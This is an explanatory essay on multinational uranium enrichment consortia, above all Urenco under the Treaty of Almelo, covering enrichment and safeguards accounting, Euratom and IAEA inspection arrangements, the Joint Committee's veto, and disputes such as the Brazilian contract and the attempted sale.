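# Multinational Uranium Enrichment Consortia, Their Safeguards, and Jointly Owned AI Clusters

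## What enrichment plants do and why states inspect them

A multinational uranium enrichment consortium is a company through which several governments, or firms close to them, own plants that raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. The two best known date from the 1970s: Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded under the Treaty of Almelo, and Eurodif, whose plant stood in France. Enriched uranium fuels most of the world's power reactors. Much more highly enriched uranium can be the explosive in a nuclear weapon, so international inspectors check what these plants do. Shared ownership complicates inspection, because several states may own a plant that one company runs in one of them, with machines whose design only some partners are allowed to see. Enrichment consortia offer half a century of experience with this division of ownership, operation and access,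 and a similar one arises when a foreign firm and a partner in the host state jointly own an AI cluster, a large set of linked AI chips in one or more data centres.

### One process, two products

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 splits readily when slow neutrons hit it, which keeps a reactor's chain reaction going. Most power reactors use ordinary water, which absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to work as fuel, so they need fuel with a higher share of uranium-235. *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* (Krass, 1983), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put the usual level at about 3%; today 4 to 5% is common.

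Uranium metal enriched to less than about 10% cannot explode in any quantity. Above that level, the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, falls steeply. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civil nuclear plants, defines uranium below 20% as low enriched and uranium at or above 20% as high enriched. It classes high enriched uranium as material that can go into a nuclear explosive without further enrichment. Weapons designers prefer about 90%, but so do the designers of some submarine and research reactors, so even very high enrichment does not prove a military purpose.

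The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to exploit the small difference in their mass, usually using a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Each separating element splits the incoming gas into a product stream, slightly richer in uranium-235, and a tails stream, slightly poorer. One element achieves little, so engineers link many into a cascade. Elements side by side increase the flow, and stages one after another increase the enrichment. The same process can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. An operator can enrich further by adding stages or by feeding the plant's own product back in, which engineers call batch recycling.

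How easily an operator could do this, and how easily anyone would notice, depends on the machine. In gaseous diffusion, compressors push the gas against a barrier full of tiny pores. Molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter and slightly faster, so they pass through more often. Each stage enriches the gas only slightly, and a plant needs a great many large stages. K-25, the American wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, formed a U almost half a mile long with close to two million square feet of buildings. According to Krass, a typical diffusion plant covers many hectares, uses an enormous amount of electricity and holds so much gas that batch recycling to high enrichment is hopeless.

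A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder whose wall moves at twice the speed of sound in air or faster. The spin presses the gas outwards, and the heavier molecules gather slightly more at the wall. Magnetic bearings and a vacuum casing keep friction and power use low. Each machine separates far better than a diffusion stage but handles very little gas, so a plant needs a large number of small machines. A centrifuge plant is much smaller than a diffusion plant, uses much less power and holds much less gas at any moment, which makes it easier to hide or to run in a way its designers did not intend.

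Although diffusion was hard to hide, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all chose it for their weapons programmes, and Krass concluded from that record that the process was highly prone to proliferation. Diffusion was out of reach for most countries, but the centrifuge brought enrichment within the means of smaller and poorer states and gave any state a better chance of enriching uranium in secret.

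### Counting the work

Tonnes of product say little about a plant's capacity, since a tonne at 4.5% takes much more effort than a tonne at 2%. The industry instead uses the separative work unit (SWU), which measures how far a plant has pulled the two isotopes apart. Let F, P and W stand for the kilograms of feed, product and tails, and x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The balance of uranium-235 fixes the feed:

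F = P × (x_P − x_W) / (x_F − x_W), with W = F − P

The separative work then follows from a value function V, which is zero for an even mixture of the isotopes and grows as a stream approaches either pure isotope:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

Making 1 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with tails at 0.25%, takes 0.0425 / 0.00461, or about 9.2 kg, of feed and leaves about 8.2 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 2.78 for the product, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, so the separative work is 2.78 + 49.0 − 44.9, or about 6.9 SWU. The operator can trade feed for separative work, or the reverse. With tails at 0.30%, the same kilogram of fuel takes 10.2 kg of feed and 6.2 SWU.

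The same formula shows why a fuel plant worries other governments. Producing a kilogram of uranium at 90%, again with 0.25% tails, takes about 208 SWU from natural uranium. With 4.5% fuel as the starting material and tails at the natural level, it takes about 46 SWU, so more than three quarters of the work is already done. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of high enriched uranium as 25 kg of contained uranium-235, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Producing that much at 90% from natural uranium takes about 5,800 SWU. Krass put the capacity of a plant that fuels several reactors at hundreds of thousands of SWU a year, and a plant with a capacity of 500,000 could do 5,800 SWU of work in about four days. But to reach 90%, the operator would have to rearrange the cascades or run the material through them repeatedly, and inspectors rely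 on the time this takes and the traces it leaves.

### Keeping the books on uranium

Inspectors start from the accounts. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones for which it can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. At least once a year or so it takes stock and compares what it finds with what the books predict. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

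MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of uranium-235 and receives 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium, which contain another 7,110 kg. It ships 7,060 kg in product and tails, and the operator measures 340 kg at the closing stocktake. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 300 + 7,110 − 7,060 − 340, or 10 kg.

This plant could be 10 kg short without any theft, because scales and sampling have errors and some uranium settles in pipes and valves. In a plant that handles gas or powder, the IAEA expects a MUF other than zero and tests the figure against the measurement uncertainty. For enrichment plants it expects a standard deviation of 0.2%, which is about 14 kg for this plant's receipts, so 10 kg is unremarkable. It is also far below 75 kg of uranium-235, the significant quantity for low enriched uranium. In a plant ten times the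 size, though, 0.2% is about 142 kg, nearly two significant quantities. A thief who took uranium gradually could then hide a serious loss within the measurement error, even if the bookkeeping were good.

Accounts also can't reveal uranium that was never entered in them, a weakness that matters more at enrichment plants than at most other plants. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists three kinds of cheating that inspectors look for: removal of declared uranium, production of extra low enriched uranium from undeclared feed, and enrichment above the declared maximum. Inspectors therefore keep separate balances for total uranium and uranium-235, and at some plants they compare the separative work implied by the declared figures with the work the plant could have done. They also check the piping against the declared design and, since 1996, have taken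 environmental samples to find particles enriched above the declared level.

In these checks, the operator takes measurements and keeps records, a state or regional authority sends reports to the IAEA and arranges access for its inspectors, and the IAEA independently verifies the information from both. A treaty determines who must accept these checks.

### Two classes of state, two inspectorates

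The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 5 March 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that meet this definition are China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. They agree not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These safeguards consist of reports, records, measurements and inspections. All parties agree not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. They retain the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which includes enriching uranium for fuel as long as they keep their other promises.

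The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards at home. Each has nevertheless concluded a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists civil facilities and the IAEA selects those it wants to inspect. They did so partly because non-nuclear-weapon states feared that inspections would put their own industries at a commercial disadvantage. A plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state can still face compulsory IAEA safeguards while an identical plant with the same shareholders, across the border in a nuclear-weapon state, comes under them only if the IAEA selects it.

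The IAEA was founded in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to see that its help does not serve military ends. Its inspectors work under agreements between the agency and states, sometimes with a regional authority as a further party. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), the IAEA's older rulebook for agreements on particular plants and materials, forbids inspectors to operate a facility or direct its staff, and requires the agency to protect commercial secrets. The state arranges for the records, submits the reports and answers for non-compliance. Agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also make the state responsible. They cover peaceful nuclear activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, regardless of who owns the shares.

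Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a regional body with supranational powers. Six states signed its treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957, and it took effect the following January. The treaty created a common nuclear market and made the European Commission responsible for checking that nuclear materials in the member states stay in the uses their users have declared. The Commission checks civil material in France, a nuclear-weapon state, as well as in Germany. The IAEA, by contrast, checks whether any material in a non-nuclear-weapon state has gone towards a nuclear explosive. A company that runs an enrichment plant in the Community must submit its nuclear material accounts directly to the Commission, not through its government, and admit the Commission's inspectors. Where Euratom and the IAEA both inspect, an agreement between them sets out how they share the work.

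### Five roles

A purely national plant raises few questions about responsibility, since one government, or a company it controls, may do everything. A shared plant forces the question, and it has five parts:

- The owner holds the shares, puts up the money and usually has a claim on the output or the profits.
- The operator runs the plant day to day, employs the staff and measures the uranium.
- The technology holder controls the design of the machines and decides who may see it.
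- The reporting party answers to an inspectorate for the accounts. At the IAEA this is a state or a regional authority; at Euratom it is the operator.
- The state that admits inspectors is normally the host state, because it controls entry to its territory.

Different pressures tend to separate these roles. An enrichment plant is expensive and needs many customers, which favors having owners from several countries, but only one management can run the site. Technology is the most sensitive of the five. A partner who learns to build centrifuges could build a second plant that no inspector knows about, while a partner who receives enriched uranium gets only that uranium. The holders of a design therefore have good reason to withhold it even from co-owners. They also limit what inspectors see, and the IAEA accepts that sensitive design documents may stay at the plant under joint seals of the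 agency and the state.

The law sets the last two roles, and buying shares does not change who holds them. A government that owns a third of a plant abroad does not thereby have to report on it or gain the right to send inspectors. The host state may be responsible for uranium that belongs to foreign customers and passes through machines that its own officials are not allowed to examine. Under the Euratom Treaty, special fissile materials, including enriched uranium, are the property of the Community, regardless of who owns the plant.

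## Urenco: three governments share one enrichment company

### Why they pooled their centrifuges

In the 1960s the United States dominated sales of enriched uranium to Western power reactors. Jack Boureston, in a history of the centrifuge for Nuclear Engineering International, suggests that fear of an American monopoly pushed European governments to learn to enrich uranium themselves. Three of them had made progress with the gas centrifuge. West Germany had set up a state-owned company at Jülich in 1964 to develop a centrifuge for industrial use, and the Netherlands had its own programme. Britain had enrichment experience from its weapons programme, for which a gaseous diffusion plant at Capenhurst had made highly enriched uranium until 1962. Together they could split development costs and sell to three home markets.

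Pooling also eased a political problem for West Germany. In 1954, as part of the agreements that ended the occupation and brought it into NATO, it had promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory. It could still enrich uranium for fuel, but a centrifuge plant under German control alone could also have produced weapons-grade uranium, and its neighbours to the east and west did not want it to have a bomb. In a joint company, the British and the Dutch would have a vote on where plants were built and where their product went. The early plants were also outside Germany. *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, a report in the left-wing German daily junge Welt, dates the start of Urenco's enrichment to 1973 at Almelo in the Netherlands and to 1985 at Gronau, 30 km away in Germany. The British and the Dutch took a risk in return, because Germany gained access to their centrifuge work and they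 could not later take that knowledge back.

American officials knew that centrifuges could serve a weapons programme, and according to the National Security Archive's *History of Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy Detailed in New Collection*, they had persuaded all three governments to keep the technology secret. By 1969 they moderately supported the joint project, although it would create a competitor for American enrichment sales. They thought it was compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a good example of Western European cooperation.

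The three governments signed their treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970, the day before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. West Germany ratified last, on 19 July 1971, and the treaty took effect the same day.

### The Joint Committee and its veto

The English text, published by the UK government as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), has seventeen articles and two annexes. Under Article I, the governments promote "joint industrial enterprises" that build and run centrifuge plants commercially, and each government has the right to take part "on a basis of equality of interest" with the others. A government can use this right itself or nominate a commercial entity to do so, which is how private German utilities came to own a third of Urenco. Participation is optional, and a government that holds no shares still has a seat on the committee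 that supervises the enterprises.

Article II creates that body, the Joint Committee. Each government sends one representative, who may bring advisers and has one vote. The chair rotates every year, and the Committee takes all its decisions by unanimous vote. It decides on:

- exports from the three countries of equipment or materials that the collaboration produces, including enriched uranium
- transfers of centrifuge information outside the three countries, and licences to use it there
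- the make-up of the joint companies, and any change to it
- the sites of major installations
- questions about safeguards and secrecy, which Articles VII and V cover in detail.

The Committee can issue directives to carry out its decisions, and the companies must follow them. Until the plants reached a capacity of 350 tonnes of separative work a year (350,000 SWU), the Committee also had to approve any clause in the main contracts that might have major financial consequences. Urenco's capacity is now almost fifty times that.

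Because the Committee decides unanimously, any one government can stop the company from exporting uranium to a new country, building on a new site or admitting a new owner. But a government needs the other two to agree before it can stop the company from doing something it is already free to do.

In Article III the governments promise not to engage in "the commercial exploitation of the gas centrifuge process" outside the collaboration, or to help anyone else do so. A government that wants a new research programme with a commercial aim must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept. If they decline and the government goes ahead, it must offer them the results on fair terms, and it may use those results itself only if they have not accepted within another four months. For customers in the three countries, but not elsewhere, the companies must use their best endeavours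 to fill every order, even if that means building new capacity. They cannot refuse such an order if the customer's country provides any missing finance.

### Weapons-grade uranium for submarines

Article VI contains the non-proliferation promises. In its first paragraph, the governments promise that no information, equipment or uranium from the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. The paragraph uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of such a state and expressly includes the parties themselves. West Germany and the Netherlands therefore promised not to use the collaboration to acquire nuclear weapons of their own, and this bound them from July 1971, almost four years before either ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paragraph does not limit what Britain does for itself, because Britain is a nuclear-weapon state.

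In the second paragraph, the governments undertake that the joint enterprises will not make "weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons" or of any other nuclear explosive. This covers only uranium made for explosives, so an enterprise could make 90% enriched uranium for submarine reactors without breaking this promise. It also covers only the joint enterprises, so a plant that the British state built and owned alone would fall outside it. None of the articles defines "weapons grade".

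These gaps became a practical matter on 29 June 2026, when Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked for its help in re-establishing a nuclear fuel cycle for defence reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, and Britain has depended on the United States for it since 1962. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), finds little in the treaty to stop the plan. Article III covers only commercial use of the centrifuge, which leaves room for a dedicated military plant, and the Joint Committee has no express power to refuse centrifuges to one of its members. According to the Panel, other governments could still exert influence through company votes. Enrichment Technology Company, which supplies the centrifuges, belongs half to Urenco and half to the French company Orano,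 so the Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives there to vote against a sale. Those votes would be an internal company matter, and the public might never learn of them.

Article IV casts doubt on this reading, because it bars each government from using information transferred under the treaty except "for the purposes of the collaboration", unless the parties agree otherwise. The annex on patents and industrial rights may qualify this rule, but a British military plant with Dutch or German design work in its machines would be hard to describe as part of a collaboration to sell enrichment commercially. The Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* that when Urenco was founded, Britain reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco has to cooperate. If the partners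 accepted such a reservation in 1970, it could be the agreement that Article IV allows for. But none of the treaty's seventeen articles contains it, and the minister did not tell parliament where to find it.

His government did not try to resist. Berendsen wrote that the British plan contributes to the security of the Netherlands and its allies, and junge Welt reported a Dutch assurance that the work would take place only at Capenhurst, not at Almelo or Gronau. The Panel thinks a separate plant is more likely than a military line inside Urenco's plant, because the partners would probably refuse to let Urenco's plant make military material.

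### Disputes and departures

If a partner objected, it could turn to Article VIII. A dispute about the meaning or application of the treaty goes first to the Joint Committee and then to the governments. If they cannot settle it, any party to the dispute may ask for arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, those two choose a chair, and the three decide by majority, with no appeal. If one side fails to appoint an arbitrator, the other can ask the President of the European Court of Human Rights to do it.

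None of this happens if another party "objects on security grounds". The article contains no test for such an objection and gives nobody the power to judge it, and a serious dispute about centrifuges will nearly always involve classified information. A government that has blocked a decision in the Committee can therefore probably block arbitration too. Arbitrators could in any case rule only on what the treaty means or how the parties apply it, so they could not replace a vote that a government withholds.

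Article XV lets any party withdraw on a year's written notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years, so none could have left before July 1982. The three governments can also end the treaty at any time by unanimous consent. The Dutch government's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, the treaty's entry in the official register, shows no withdrawals.

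A government that left would still be bound by the non-proliferation promises, the safeguards and the secrecy rules, which Article XVII keeps in force until the parties agree on replacements. Article XVII does not preserve the ban on commercial competition in Article III or the Committee's veto over exports. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, a departing government could therefore set up a rival company and choose its own customers, but it would still have to keep centrifuge designs secret and away from bomb-makers.

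### The company

The treaty's "joint industrial enterprises" became Urenco Limited, an English private company founded on 31 August 1971. Its founders were the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN) and Uranit, a German firm owned by the chemical company Hoechst and the electricity companies RWE and Preussenelektra. According to Urenco's *Governance* page, the British government now holds its third through Enrichment Investments Limited, and the Dutch government holds its third through UCN. The utilities E.ON and RWE own the German third equally. German newspapers reported in November 2026 that the federal government wants to buy the German third, but neither the government nor the utilities have confirmed this.

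Owning shares gives a government little control over the plants. Urenco's board runs the business under British company law. In December 2019 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in a letter that signing contracts is a matter for the board and that the state, as a shareholder, does not see the contracts. The Dutch state also votes on the Joint Committee, which, Urenco says, supervises the company on proliferation but has no role in daily operations. No article states that limit explicitly, but it follows from the list of powers in Article II, which covers sites and exports but not the running of a plant. One listed power could be interpreted broadly, because it lets the Committee decide on "appropriate measures" when technical or economic developments are likely to affect the business significantly.

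Urenco's capacity is divided among four sites, including a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, which opened in 2010 under a separate treaty with the United States. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* puts total capacity at 17.2 million SWU a year, little more than the 16.9 million that *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) gave for the end of 2012. Capacity is about to grow. The table, in thousands of SWU a year, draws on the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) and, for Eunice, its *Urenco USA is halfway through its planned expansion* (2026). The figure for Capenhurst is the total minus the other three.

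| Plant | Host state | Capacity | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almelo | Netherlands | 5,100 (January 2025) | 1,500 more by 2030 |
| Gronau | Germany | 3,600 (January 2025) | probably 300 more |
| Capenhurst | Britain | about 4,000 | a separate line for uranium enriched up to 20% |
| Eunice | United States | 4,650 (April 2026) | 350 more by 2027, perhaps 2,100 later |

These estimates are rough. The Panel used 4,900 for Eunice as it stood in 2023, before the new machines were installed. In August 2026 Urenco (2026) reported that it had built the new centrifuge hall at Almelo, installed the first new machines at Gronau and finished extending the life of two plants at Capenhurst.

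Just over a quarter of Urenco's capacity is thus in a country that did not sign the Treaty of Almelo. The plants in the three signatory countries are roughly similar in size, and none of those governments depends entirely on a partner's territory for enrichment. In the 1970s, by contrast, Germany had no plant on its territory and wanted to sell Urenco's uranium to a customer that the Dutch distrusted.

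### The Dutch and the Brazilian contract

In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight power reactors and with plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had wanted centrifuge technology, but Germany could not supply it without British and Dutch consent. Brazil instead got the jet nozzle, a German process that separates isotopes by blowing gas around a tight curve. The Treaty of Almelo covers only centrifuges, so Britain and the Netherlands had no say over the jet nozzle.

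Urenco was to enrich uranium for the first of the German reactors planned for Brazil, and the three governments' Joint Committee had to approve the export. Britain and West Germany were willing, but many members of the Dutch parliament were not, because the used fuel would contain plutonium that Brazil might extract in its German-built reprocessing plant. They wanted an international arrangement for storing the plutonium before Urenco delivered anything. The dispute became linked to plans to enlarge the Almelo plant, and in March 1978 tens of thousands of people demonstrated in the town. Later that year the Dutch government let the contract go ahead, on the understanding that the governments would settle the storage arrangement before deliveries began.

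The need for unanimity gave the strictest partner bargaining power. Under majority voting, the two willing governments could have approved the export without discussing plutonium storage. Instead, the parliament of a country with little commercial stake in the reactor contract could delay a major German export and force its concern onto the agenda. The treaty gave West Germany no way to avoid this. Urenco had no duty under Article III to fill Brazil's order because Brazil was outside the three countries, and West Germany could not have left the treaty before 1982.

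The Dutch gain was modest, though, because the veto covered only the uranium that Urenco enriched, not the reactors, the reprocessing plant or the nozzle technology in the deal. Brazil could also have turned to the United States or the Soviet Union, which both sold enrichment abroad. In that case, a firm refusal would have lost Urenco a customer without keeping fuel from Brazil, so a Dutch government that cared about plutonium had reason to approve the supply with a condition instead. The condition was not tested early, because the first of the reactors to be finished did not start up until 2000.

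The quarrel also strengthened the case in Bonn for a plant on German soil, which was built at Gronau. The plant reduced Germany's exposure to Dutch licensing and street protest, but it did not legally free Germany from its partners, since the Joint Committee had to approve the site and exports from any plant require the same unanimous vote. Using a veto can give the other partners a reason to rely less on the one that used it, and in a joint company they can do that by placing the next investment elsewhere.

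The Dutch government can still veto Urenco's exports, but it has to choose to do so. After Urenco shipped depleted uranium to Russia in 2019, D66 members of parliament pointed out in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020) that each partner country has a veto on exports, and asked whether it was right that the Netherlands had not used it. They also asked whether the Committee's rules of procedure were public. In the 1970s members of parliament could follow the Brazilian contract and press their government about it, but the D66 members were asking about shipments that had already left.

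### The attempt to sell the company

The second test came when owners wanted to sell. By 2013, E.ON and RWE had wanted to sell for more than a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power settled the matter for them. The British government wanted to sell public assets to reduce its debt. On 22 April 2013, according to Reuters' *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake*, it announced that it would go ahead after securing the agreement of its Dutch and German partners. The Dutch government had argued in 2012 that the existing owners should stay for security reasons. In May 2013 it too agreed to sell, partly because a buyer would pay more per share for full control than for a third of the company.

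The veto applied because Article II gives the Joint Committee a vote on any change in the "composition" of the joint companies, and the governments took this to include a sale of shares. Each government attached conditions to its consent, and the Dutch asked for the most. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, they wanted the three governments to keep rights that would override those of the new owners. The governments would approve every shareholder and the size of its holding, and could take away a shareholder's votes. They would have a say in hiring directors and could dismiss any who exposed the company to proliferation or safety risks. They would also oversee new enrichment contracts and could veto later sales of shares. British and German officials and possible buyers replied that nobody would want the company on those terms.

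Hibbs and Rengifo thought the danger was smaller than the Dutch did. Under the treaties, the governments guard the centrifuge designs, and shareholders have no right to see them. A buyer who wanted a plant in its own country would need all three governments to agree, and one European expert told them that in such a case "the Netherlands would say no". They acknowledged, however, that outside investors might press the Committee to weaken its oversight. The Dutch worry makes more sense in that light, because the Committee's veto covers a fixed list, and a new majority owner could do much that is not on it, such as replacing directors or choosing what to invest in. Nobody had needed to write rules for such actions while the owners were two governments and two domestic utilities.

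Hibbs and Rengifo expected that the governments might reach an agreement in November 2013, but it took until October 2016. By then the three governments had settled on a Dutch bill that would protect their non-proliferation and security interests after a sale. The Dutch government could not submit it because E.ON and RWE would not accept it. According to a German news report of November 2016, *Umbau scheitert an RWE und E.ON*, the companies said they could not agree to a structure that would reduce Urenco's value and make a sale almost impossible. In June 2017 the Dutch government published the unsubmitted bill and promised to look for alternatives. Members of parliament were still asking about the results in January 2020.

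The sale failed even though all three governments on the Joint Committee had agreed to it. E.ON and RWE, which had no seat there, were the owners who most wanted to leave, but they chose to keep their shares. The need for unanimity still shaped the outcome, because any sale had to meet the demands of the most cautious government, and those demands made the shares worth less to a buyer. The governments could tolerate the failed sale, since every share stayed in the three countries, but E.ON and RWE were left with a business that was no longer related to the rest of theirs.

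In 2020, members of the Tweede Kamer disagreed about whether shares were a sensible instrument. Members of the VVD, a liberal party, argued that the safety of uranium exports belongs in legislation, under democratic control, and that a shareholder's powers do not suit the task. GroenLinks, the green party, wanted the government to get as much as it could out of its shareholding. The failed sale gives some support to each side. The three governments tried to replace ownership with public law, but rules strong enough to satisfy all of them put off the private owners whose consent they needed. However, holding the shares had not let the Dutch government see Urenco's contracts.

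The utilities may now be able to sell their stake without the veto blocking them. On 13 November 2026, *Bund will sich an Atomfirma Urenco beteiligen* (Käckenhoff and Hansen, 2026) relayed reports in two German newspapers that Berlin wants to take over the German third for geostrategic reasons. The government and both companies declined to comment, but sources in the Bundestag confirmed the reports to dpa-AFX (*Bund könnte Eons und RWEs Urenco-Anteil kaufen*). A new line in the draft budget for 2027 sets aside €4 billion for stakes in energy companies. If all of it is for Urenco, it would value the whole company at up to €12 billion. The utilities' reported reasons for selling now include Urenco's growing military work at Britain's request, a reason that did not exist in 2013.

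A purchase by Berlin would still change the make-up of the company and, as the governments read Article II, would need a unanimous vote. The Dutch conditions of 2013 addressed fears of owners from outside the three countries, and Germany has had a seat on the Joint Committee since 1971. If governments owned all three thirds, Germany could vote its own shares on questions like the British submarine fuel, where the Committee has no express veto and the partners exert influence through company votes.

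## Who reports and who inspects at Urenco's plants

### Article VII of the Treaty of Almelo

The governments that founded Urenco relied on existing safeguards procedures instead of creating an inspectorate for it. Article VII of the Treaty of Almelo, in the UK government's text, requires "appropriate safeguards procedures" to verify the promises about nuclear weapons in Article VI. In the Netherlands and West Germany, which belonged to Euratom, the partners used Euratom's procedures. Britain was outside Euratom when it signed in 1970, so on British territory the treaty relied on the British government's own measures for accounting for material and equipment. Any duties that a partner accepted in an agreement with the IAEA also applied.

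The British part of this arrangement was the weakest because British officials at Capenhurst would be checking a company in which a British state firm held a third of the shares, whereas Euratom's inspectors at Almelo worked for a body outside the Dutch government. To make sure that each side's procedures worked, the partners agreed to "consultations and exchanges of visits", in which the European Commission could take part where required. A Dutch official could go to Capenhurst and see how the British kept their accounts. But Article VII does not specify how often such visits take place, what a visitor may see, or what remedy a dissatisfied visitor has. The Joint Committee decides these questions unanimously, so a government whose procedures the others found inadequate could veto the remedy.

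The Committee has no such power over Euratom. Article X does not change Dutch and German duties under the Euratom Treaty, so the three governments could not exempt the Almelo plant from a Commission inspection by agreement among themselves.

### What the operator owes Euratom

Euratom deals with companies directly. Under the Euratom Treaty, the operator of an enrichment plant must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the Commission and keep records of its nuclear material. The Commission's inspectors have access at all times to places, data and people connected with that material. If an operator breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take its nuclear material away.

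A Commission regulation sets the detailed rules. In the first Urenco plants' early years this was Regulation 3227/76, of October 1976. Regulation 302/2005 replaced it, and Regulation 2025/974 replaced that in 2025. Under the 2005 rules, an operator had to take a physical inventory every calendar year and send the Commission a material balance report within 30 days of it. The operator also had to send a list of each month's inventory changes within 15 days of the month's end. The treaty determines who reports to whom, so revising the regulation cannot change that.

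### How the 1973 agreement divides the work

Euratom's inspections alone did not satisfy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its non-nuclear-weapon members also needed an agreement with the IAEA. The treaty allows states to conclude such an agreement together, and seven members of the Community, including West Germany and the Netherlands, did so with Euratom and the IAEA in Brussels on 5 April 1973. The IAEA published the agreement as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193. Britain and France belonged to the Community but are not parties, because they are nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's list of additions to INFCIRC/193 dates its entry into force to 21 February 1977, more than three years after Almelo began enriching uranium.

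When the Community's members signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they insisted that an agreement with the IAEA must not affect their rights and duties within the Community. The IAEA had to assure countries outside Europe that the Europeans were not simply inspecting themselves. Article 3 of the agreement is meant to meet both needs. Euratom applies its own safeguards and cooperates with the IAEA, which applies its safeguards so that it can verify Euratom's findings. The IAEA must make "independent measurements and observations", but it must also take account of how effective Euratom's system is, and Article 31 requires it to make full use of that system. Much of the later argument between the two bodies was about how many measurements independent verification required.

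Operators report to Euratom, which in turn reports to the IAEA. Articles 51 to 58 require Euratom to ensure that operators keep records for every material balance area and retain them for at least five years. For each batch of enriched uranium, the records give the total uranium and the uranium-235 in grams, and show where the batch came from and where it went. Under Article 6 of the Protocol, an annex on how the two bodies cooperate, Euratom collects and analyses the operators' reports and keeps central accounts. It then sends the IAEA a report of inventory changes every month and a material balance report after each stocktake. Article 68 requires a special report without delay if Euratom believes that the amount of missing material may exceed an agreed limit.

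These reports reach the IAEA some time after the event. The British version of the working rules, printed in the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979), allowed 60 days after the end of the month to report inventory changes, and the Commission called this part of the rules fully comparable with those for the other members. If a cylinder left a plant on 1 March, the IAEA might not learn of it from the accounts until 30 May. That is soon enough for low enriched uranium, where the IAEA aims to detect a loss within about a year. For high enriched uranium it aims for about a month, so inspectors at the plant would have to notice if it started making weapons-grade material, because the accounts would arrive too late.

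The IAEA can make three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check Euratom's first report on a plant's material and verify material that enters or leaves the participating states. Routine inspections compare reports with records and records with the uranium itself. The IAEA can also make special inspections if Euratom's information is not good enough for it to do its own job. Under Articles 74 and 75, inspectors may measure the material themselves, watch the operator take samples and obtain duplicates, check the operator's instruments, and use cameras and seals.

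Article 76 limits a routine inspection to the records and to "strategic points" that the IAEA and Euratom have agreed in advance. At centrifuge plants, they needed a separate negotiation to settle whether any of those points lay inside the cascade halls. For a plant that stays at or below 5% enrichment, the IAEA normally gives a week's notice, though it may make some routine visits unannounced and at random. Euratom can object to a particular inspector, and both Euratom and the host state may send their own people along as long as they do not delay the work. The IAEA needs Euratom's agreement to go beyond the agreed points. If Euratom refuses, the dispute goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and possibly to five arbitrators, but the Board can demand urgent action in the meantime.

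Both Euratom and the host state can be answerable in such a dispute. The articles on non-compliance apply to "the Community or a State, in so far as either Party is individually concerned". If Gronau's accounts were late, the fault would lie with Euratom, and if German police stopped an inspector at the gate, it would lie with Germany. Fault would be harder to assign if Euratom had accepted false figures from a German operator. Urenco would not answer to the IAEA in any of these cases. Euratom and the IAEA jointly write each plant's facility attachment, and neither the company nor its shareholders are parties to it.

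### From watching to joint teams

In the 1973 Protocol, Euratom and the IAEA tried to avoid duplicating inspections by having IAEA inspectors observe Euratom's. Under Article 14, IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and must limit themselves to observing the Euratom inspectors whenever that achieves their purpose. They may do other things only if the working rules provide for it, or if they find it essential and urgent for unforeseeable reasons. Euratom tells the IAEA in advance which items it will inspect so the IAEA can decide whether to attend. Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers, or an inspection report if the IAEA did not attend.

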